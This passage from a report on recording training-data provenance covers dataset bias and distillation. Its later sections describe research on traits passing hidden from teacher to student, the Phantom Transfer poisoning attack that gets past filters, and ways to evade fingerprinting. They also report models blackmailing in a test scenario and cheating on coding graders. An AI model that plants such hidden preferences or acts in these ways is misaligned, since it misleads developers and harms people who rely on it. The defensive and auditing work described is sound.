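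*Data Caricatures* (2025) compared how 16 automated filters treat African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American Language. Most of the filters were less likely to remove transcripts of natural speech than song lyrics and social media posts, but few such transcripts exist online. The study therefore suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

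*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters didn't remove most of the toxic text. But they removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of the mentions of named entities, such as people and places, that the study tracked. A developer who recorded the mix of languages and dialects before and after each filter could see which filters changed the mix.

### Tracing bias to documents

Knowing what is in a corpus doesn't establish what made the model biased. An early attempt to find out used word embeddings, a forerunner of today's language models that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured whether science words were closer to male words than arts words were, then estimated each document's contribution:

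```
lean(word)   = average similarity to male words
               − average similarity to female words
bias         = (average lean of science words
               − average lean of arts words) / spread of leans
effect of d  = bias(whole corpus) − bias(corpus without d)
```

They used influence functions to estimate the last line without retraining for every document. This was quick because the test involves few words, and removing a document affects only the words in it. To check the estimates, they removed groups of documents, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely (r² of at least 0.985).

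In a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents the method ranked highest cut the bias score by 40%, compared with 4% for ten documents chosen by a simpler word-counting method. Removing 0.07% of the articles from 20 years of the New York Times reversed the score. The articles that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists, and those that reduced it included one about the barriers facing women in astronomy.

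The reversal is less impressive than it sounds because the score depends heavily on a few rare words, such as "hers" and "astronomy". A handful of articles can change those words' positions without changing much else. But when Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the corpus, the bias nearly disappeared from a second type of embedding too. They suggest combining the estimates with metadata. A newspaper could add up the estimates by year or section to see where the bias is concentrated, if the corpus still has those fields.

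### Counts that predict a model's bias

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had no demographic records for the images in LAION-400M, so they created their own in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software found about 200 million human figures in the dataset's images and labelled each one's perceived gender and race. People labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest. People labelled as Black appeared with such captions 51% more often than expected, and people labelled as White 22% less often.

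They then calculated how often each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", accompanied pictures of women rather than men. These counts explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words in both Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

The 60–70% figure means that someone who knew the counts could predict fairly well which words a model treats as male or female, not that the counts caused that share of the bias. The rest may come from indirect associations or from the training process. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

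Political slant offers a similar example, this time using the sources themselves. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied several open models, including Falcon2, which its developers trained on a web corpus called RefinedWeb. The prediction and the test went as follows:

1. *Sources.* The researchers classed 94 popular American news outlets by whether more of their articles leaned left or right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning ones 0.22%, a ratio of about six to one. This predicts a left-leaning model.
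2. *Text.* Language models read a sample of 194,335 documents and found 2.27 left-leaning ones for every right-leaning one.
3. *Positions.* The researchers counted the documents for and against eight kinds of policy. On environmental protection, 839 were in favour and 217 against, a score of (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. On free-market economic policy the score was −0.49.
4. *Model.* Falcon2's answers to statements from European voting guides followed the same pattern. Across the eight policies, the correlation between corpus and model was 0.88.

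The web addresses alone predicted the direction of the slant, though they exaggerated the imbalance in the text. The researchers couldn't do the first step for three of the study's six datasets because the records had no addresses.

However, the comparison covers only eight policies, and the positions in the pretraining corpora were all very similar, so Falcon2's answers would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues therefore say they found an association, not a cause.

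### Adding the suspect text

A stronger test is to add the text to a model's training data and see what changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with news scripted by the Chinese government in *State media control influences large language models*. They continued pretraining separate copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese in training, each on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. Each copy then got the same English post-training.

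All three collections made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the greatest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80% of the time. The second collection covered the same events as the scripted news, so the subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers also searched for such text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 3.1 million, shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a state-backed app. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded state media by web address would have missed most of these documents. Finding the rest required comparing the text with saved copies of the originals.

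The evidence for commercial models is indirect, because outsiders can't see or change the training data. Waight and colleagues report on the study's website that nine annotators who didn't know which answer was which rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

### A neutral base and a biased model

A balanced set of pretraining sources doesn't guarantee a balanced model. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, swapped the countries' names, and asked which side had acted more justifiably.

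Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their makers' region. That count alone could be due to chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also accounted for the size of each shift was significant (p = 0.032). Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

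Bladon and Bent didn't measure whether Qwen's pretraining sources were balanced, and they acknowledge that the earlier model may have had preferences their questions didn't reveal. Their result is also compatible with the Llama 2 experiment, because they asked Qwen the main questions in English, whereas the scripted news most clearly affected answers in Chinese.

An invented example shows how balanced sources could still produce a biased model. A company pretrains on equal amounts of news from countries A and B. It then pays people to choose the better of two answers about disputes between the countries. People from A make up 80% of the annotators, and each group prefers the answer that favours its own country 70% of the time. Answers that favour A then win

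```
0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%
```

of the comparisons, and post-training teaches the model to prefer them. Someone who looked only at the pretraining sources would expect no slant. A record of the annotators' countries would give a warning, but not if the company had caused the slant through its own instructions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's region affects its training data, its choice of languages and its moderation rules, which makes the causes hard to separate from outside.

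### How refusals change the mix

Opt-outs can change the balance of a corpus because some kinds of site opt out more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets rated by a media-rating site. They found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The figure was 55.4% for outlets with high factual standards and 3.7% for those with low standards. *Is Misinformation More Open?* likewise found that misinformation sites rarely block AI crawlers.

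If a corpus originally took equal amounts from neutral and right-leaning outlets, obeying these refusals would reduce the neutral share from 50% to about 30%:

```
(1 − 0.580) / [(1 − 0.580) + (1 − 0.041)] ≈ 30%
```

Real corpora have moved in the same direction, but less sharply. In FineWeb, a large English web corpus, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused this. Their measure of partisanship is rough, because it depends on whether Democrats or Republicans shared a site's links. Typical word pairs on the "left" sites included "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", which suggests some of them were universities or research bodies.

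A quarter of the thousand most popular websites block OpenAI's crawler, compared with about a tenth of the top million, so obeying these refusals shifts a corpus towards less popular sites and could also help smaller voices. The share of FineWeb that scored well on an automated test of educational value rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

Large publishers can sell access to content they won't provide for free. Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. A developer with enough money can therefore add back some of the missing journalism, while builders of open corpora usually can't.

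Filtering data by licence can also change its geographic balance. In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, most of the speech hours credited to Asian organisations came from YODAS, a collection of YouTube audio. A developer who obeyed YouTube's ban on outside crawling would lose most of Asia's share of the speech data, at least as the audit measures it.

*The Common Pile v0.1* leaves out most of the world's languages because its builders chose to filter out non-English text, not because of open licensing. They also set their web quality filter to an extremely low threshold, which should have kept more dialect writing than a strict filter would. Most public-domain books are old, so relying on them brings older attitudes into the corpus.

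Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often developers sample the remaining sites. If only 42% of neutral outlets allow crawling, a developer could give each of them about 2.4 times its usual weight. That would restore the political balance numerically, but repeating one newspaper's articles doesn't replace another's missing reporting. Asking under-represented publishers for permission, and paying them, would do more for representation and creators' rights.

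### The privacy of demographic records

To measure whether a corpus represents a group fairly, someone has to record who belongs to the group. For many groups this means storing facts about ethnicity, religion or sexuality that people may have good reason to keep private. A government could use the same records to identify members of a minority.

Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only on request and under terms of use. They say the labels are not for surveillance or profiling. The labels are guesses based on appearance. More than half of the figures had no clear race label, and the gender categories left out non-binary people. In a check of 648 images, human annotators agreed only moderately with each other on race, and the classifier agreed with them about as well. An error could, without a person's knowledge, put them in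 a category they would reject.

Inferring an author's group from their writing creates a similar danger. A developer could use a program that recognises African American Language to add more of it to a corpus, but also to remove it more thoroughly.

Girrbach and colleagues recommend asking people to identify themselves where possible. This is practical for paid annotators and volunteers who record their voices. A curator can then publish group totals instead of individual answers, as a data statement does. Very small groups need more care, since a total of two speakers from one village may be enough to identify them. A safer approach for billions of web pages, whose authors nobody can ask, is to measure language and place of publication for the whole corpus and study sensitive traits in a small sample under controlled access.

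## What must be recorded when models learn from other models?

Much of the data used in post-training is synthetic, meaning a model wrote it, so a curator can't ask the author about their background. Developers call it distillation when they train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is appealing because it can cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance, as Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* explains.

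The record for a synthetic answer needs to identify the teacher, the model that generated it, by version as well as name, because developers often release several versions under one name. It also needs the prompt, because the same version answers different prompts differently. The prompt includes any system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer puts before every request. Labels on AI-generated media usually leave out these details and show only that some model was involved.

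### Traits that pass through harmless-looking answers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists never explicitly mentioned cats, so a filter for the trait would have removed nothing. Student models fine-tuned on the numbers still sometimes came to prefer cats. This happened reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

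The effect seems to depend on teacher and student having the same starting weights. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, note that it almost disappeared when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4o's data. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about J·d, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by s:

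```
s     = η · Jᵀ · J · d        (η is the learning rate)
s · d = η · |J · d|² ≥ 0
```

The last line can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. Chauhan and Shah's *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* describes an extreme case in which a student trained on pure noise inherited its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two had started out identical. The calculation doesn't strictly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

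*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that works between model families. The teachers were Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A system prompt told the teacher to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to 52,000 everyday requests from a public dataset called Alpaca. The researchers then applied two filters:

- About 100 search patterns for each target removed answers containing words such as "British" or "sterling".
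- GPT-5.1-mini, which had a description of the attack, rated each remaining answer three times for positive feeling towards the target. A single rating above zero was enough to remove the answer.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on Gemma's filtered answers. Models trained on answers written without the system prompt rarely named it.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Further check by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
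|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, and none stopped the attack consistently. They call the improvements from the strongest ones marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. With the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%. The main datasets were also unusually heavily poisoned, since every answer came from a teacher model with the hidden instruction. In a separate test, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, unlike with the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

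*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) used ordinary public models with known faults as teachers, and nobody had planted the traits it studied. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts modelled on Olmo 3's post-training data, and a student model from another family learned from the answers.

| | Negative emotion | Blackmail | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B |
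| Student | Qwen3.5 9B, pretrained version | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Filter | Removed 1,011 answers with any negative emotion | Removed 844 role-play prompts | Removed the four China-related answers |
| Result after filtering | Average score of 0.68 out of 10, above a student of Llama | 26% of trials, compared with 5% before training | Denied about 35% of documented facts, compared with 1% before training |

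The blackmail test is a contrived scenario in which an AI agent discovers someone's affair in their emails. The student used blackmail in 26% of trials with or without filtering. But when Conmy kept the 844 prompts and had a better-behaved model answer them, the rate fell to 8.7%.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found the same pattern at Google DeepMind in a version of Gemini trained only to imitate example answers. Using a different teacher for small sets of prompts eliminated blackmail and a confusion about dates. Dropping those prompts did not, presumably because the rest of the data still came from the old teacher. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

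Student models can also pick up a teacher's reasoning habits. In koghuashvili's *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (2026), the teacher had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for its choices. Its students also learned to make excuses for breaking a rule, even when they were trained on dilemmas in which either choice was allowed.

Students don't always inherit their teacher's traits, however. Conmy found almost no blackmail when the student was a small Qwen model. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on output from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is heavily censored on Chinese politics. The students got better at financial reasoning without becoming more censored. The researchers work for CTGT, which released one of these students, so an independent test would be useful. The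 subject may explain the difference from Conmy's result, because financial questions leave a teacher little room to express other attitudes. Draganov and colleagues found that open-ended prompts transmitted a preference much better than narrower ones.

### How good a warning is the teacher's name?

If nobody can see an inherited trait in the data, a record of who wrote the data may be the best warning available. That argument has four premises:

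1. A teacher's trait can pass to a student through answers that don't display it.
2. Inspecting the answers can't reveal the trait.
3. Somebody can discover the trait by testing the teacher.
4. The record identifies the teacher correctly.

The experiments above support the claim that traits can be passed on this way, but they don't yet let a developer predict when it will happen. The claim about inspection is too strong, because some of the answers that an informed judge removed from the pro-British data were recognisably British, including "Bin liners" and "Oh, love, how dreadful". Conmy suspects that the filters also missed looser associations, such as London with rain. The remaining data may have contained many clues too faint to notice individually.

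In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed in *GhostBusters* that a program can recover such clues. They tested GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait without being told what it is, on the poisoned *Phantom Transfer* answers and clean versions of them. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI, Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and each of 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean twin. The test used the original filter against open references to the target. For the four targets, GradDiff returned the themes British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history.

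Rosser and colleagues also tested ways to remove the preference. According to Barlark, when their best method chose 1% of the poisoned answers to replace with clean counterparts, the rate at which the student mentioned the target fell from 63% to 31%. Replacing the same number of answers at random lowered it only to 61%.

These results show that inspection can sometimes reveal the trait, but the teacher's name is still worth recording. The researchers knew that the dataset was poisoned, and few curators have a clean version of every answer for comparison. Finding a theme such as US politics also doesn't prove that a dataset is poisoned, since many harmless datasets contain it. Barlark reports that the methods were expensive and that early attempts in more realistic settings failed. Recording the teacher takes almost no effort, and it lets a developer know which model to test before training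 begins.

Testing the teacher works well for faults like those Conmy studied, where Gemma 4 resorted to blackmail in nearly every trial and Qwen3.5 denied about 44% of the documented facts. Testing would not have revealed the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, because the teachers were ordinary models and the preference came from the system prompt. A record that listed only "Gemma 3 12B" would be accurate but would make the data look safe. The record should therefore include the system prompt, but an attacker would omit it or replace it with a harmless one, so teacher records are much more useful for detecting accidental faults than deliberate attacks.

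Data can also instil a preference without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of truly random numbers. They estimated which numbers would push a model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite, then excluded some of the others from the training signal, which changed the models' stated favourites. A record of the data's author would list only a random number generator, so developers also need to record how they selected examples and which parts they excluded from training.

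A dataset that seems safe alone may not be safe in a mixture. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary system prompt, so that only 20% of the mixture was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%. They suggest that the model learned from the contrast to link the bad behaviour to the special prompt. A training record should therefore list each part of the mixture and its share.

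### Testing for an undeclared parent

When a publisher doesn't name a base model, investigators need a way to identify it from the model's behaviour. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, do this with prompts so strange that later fine-tuning is unlikely to affect the model's response to them. Their test has four steps:

1. Generate a prompt from random and very unlikely tokens.
2. Record the base model's reply when it always chooses the most likely next token.
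3. Adjust the prompt until the base model and some fine-tuned copies of it reliably give that reply.
4. Send the prompt to the suspect model and check whether the reply matches.

The prompt and its reply make a fingerprint. A model's owner can publish hashes of the fingerprints before release, then reveal a fingerprint to prove that they didn't invent it after seeing the suspect model.

Tsai and colleagues also derive a limit on how much one round of weight changes can alter the log-probability of a fingerprint's reply:

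```
change ≤ η L² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)] + a small error
```

Here η is the learning rate, L is the largest possible gradient, ρ is the share of fine-tuning prompts as strange as the fingerprint, n is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. If ρ is close to zero and δ is 5%, an update on 128 examples could still cause up to 24% of the largest possible change. Fine-tuning involves many updates, and the derivation assumes that the effects of ordinary examples roughly cancel out. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula.

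Researchers tested ten fingerprints for each of four base models. After they fine-tuned the models on five datasets, 93% to 100% of the fingerprints still matched. They then tested nine public models derived from Llama 2 7B. Two matched all ten fingerprints, and the rest matched at least two, with a medical model matching only two. None of five unrelated models matched any fingerprints, but five models are too few to establish a low false-match rate. Even if 45% of unrelated models would give a false match, a test of five would find none about 5% of the time.

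A company that wants to hide a model's origin can block unusual prompts. A simple filter rejected every standard fingerprint for Llama 2 7B. Less unusual fingerprints got through 80% of the time, and 80% of them matched after fine-tuning, compared with 100% of the standard ones.

The most important limit of fingerprints for synthetic data is that distillation can weaken or erase them. An investigator can use them to detect that somebody fine-tuned a faulty model, but may miss a student model that only learned from the faulty model's answers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, by Shi, Zheng and colleagues, presents a test for whether a student was distilled from a given teacher. The test requires the student's weights but only query access to the teacher, so it doesn't work on students available only through a company's service.

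Fingerprints can still help assess the risk of subliminal learning by showing whether a teacher and student share a base model. Knowing the base also helps investigators look for hidden behaviour in the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions to find behaviour the models had acquired, including through subliminal learning.

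### Fields in the current standards

The existing standards can hold most of this information, but in different places. Croissant 1.1 is the most flexible because it includes PROV's vocabulary. Suppose an invented commercial model, Heron 2.1, writes answers for version 2.0 of Flood QA, and a developer uses the result to train a model called River Bot. The PROV record could look like this:

```
used(ex:write-answers, ex:heron-2.1, -)
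used(ex:write-answers, ex:system-prompt, -)
used(ex:write-answers, ex:questions, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:flood-qa-2.0, ex:write-answers, -)

used(ex:train, ex:flood-qa-2.0, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:river-bot, ex:train, -)
```

A curator could list the teacher as an ancestor of the dataset in CycloneDX's pedigree field. SPDX's "trained on" relationship can link River Bot to Flood QA. The Data & Trust Alliance's schema has no separate field for the teacher's name, version or prompts.

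The EU's public summary names some teacher models, but neither it nor California's disclosure lists the datasets each teacher generated, which developers would need to know for a recall. Developers also have a reason to conceal their use of a teacher if it broke the provider's terms of use, such as OpenAI's.

### Recalling a faulty teacher

Suppose Heron's maker discovers that version 2.1 plays down flood warnings. Version 2.0 doesn't have the fault. An investigator can use lineage records to find everything downstream of version 2.1:

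```
affected = {Heron 2.1}
repeat until nothing new appears:
    add datasets that contain an affected model's output
    add datasets that include an affected dataset
    add models trained on an affected dataset
    add models fine-tuned from an affected model
```

| Round | Item found | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flood QA 2.0, a dataset | Heron 2.1 wrote 30,000 of its 40,000 answers |
| 2 | Emergency Advice, a dataset | Includes Flood QA 2.0 |
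| 2 | River Bot, a model | Trained on Flood QA 2.0 |
| 3 | Rescue Guide, a model | Trained on Emergency Advice |
| 3 | Council Helper, a model | Fine-tuned from River Bot |
| 3 | Harbour Questions, a dataset | River Bot wrote its answers |
| 4 | Harbour Bot, a model | Trained on Harbour Questions |

The search leaves out Boat Repair QA because the dataset's record shows that Heron 2.0 wrote the answers. If the record listed only "Heron", without a version number, the investigator would have to check the dataset and every model trained on it.

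A model on the list was exposed to the fault but may not have it, so the investigator should put the questions that revealed the fault in Heron to all four models. Flood QA might make up only 5% of Emergency Advice, which would make inheritance less likely, judging by Draganov and colleagues' evidence. But Clarke and colleagues' experiment shows that a small share doesn't rule out the fault, so Rescue Guide would still need to be tested.

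To repair Flood QA, its curator could delete every answer that Heron 2.1 wrote, including those that never mention a warning. A content filter would remove only the obviously bad ones. If the curator saved the prompts, another model could answer the same 30,000 questions, and the dataset would keep its coverage. Developers would then need to retrain the affected models, starting with River Bot. Until River Bot is retrained, nobody should use it to write new answers for Harbour Questions.

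The search will miss anyone who used these models or datasets without declaring it. The investigator might find an undeclared copy of Council Helper by testing suspect models for River Bot's fingerprints. An undeclared Harbour Bot would be harder to find, because it learned only from River Bot's answers.
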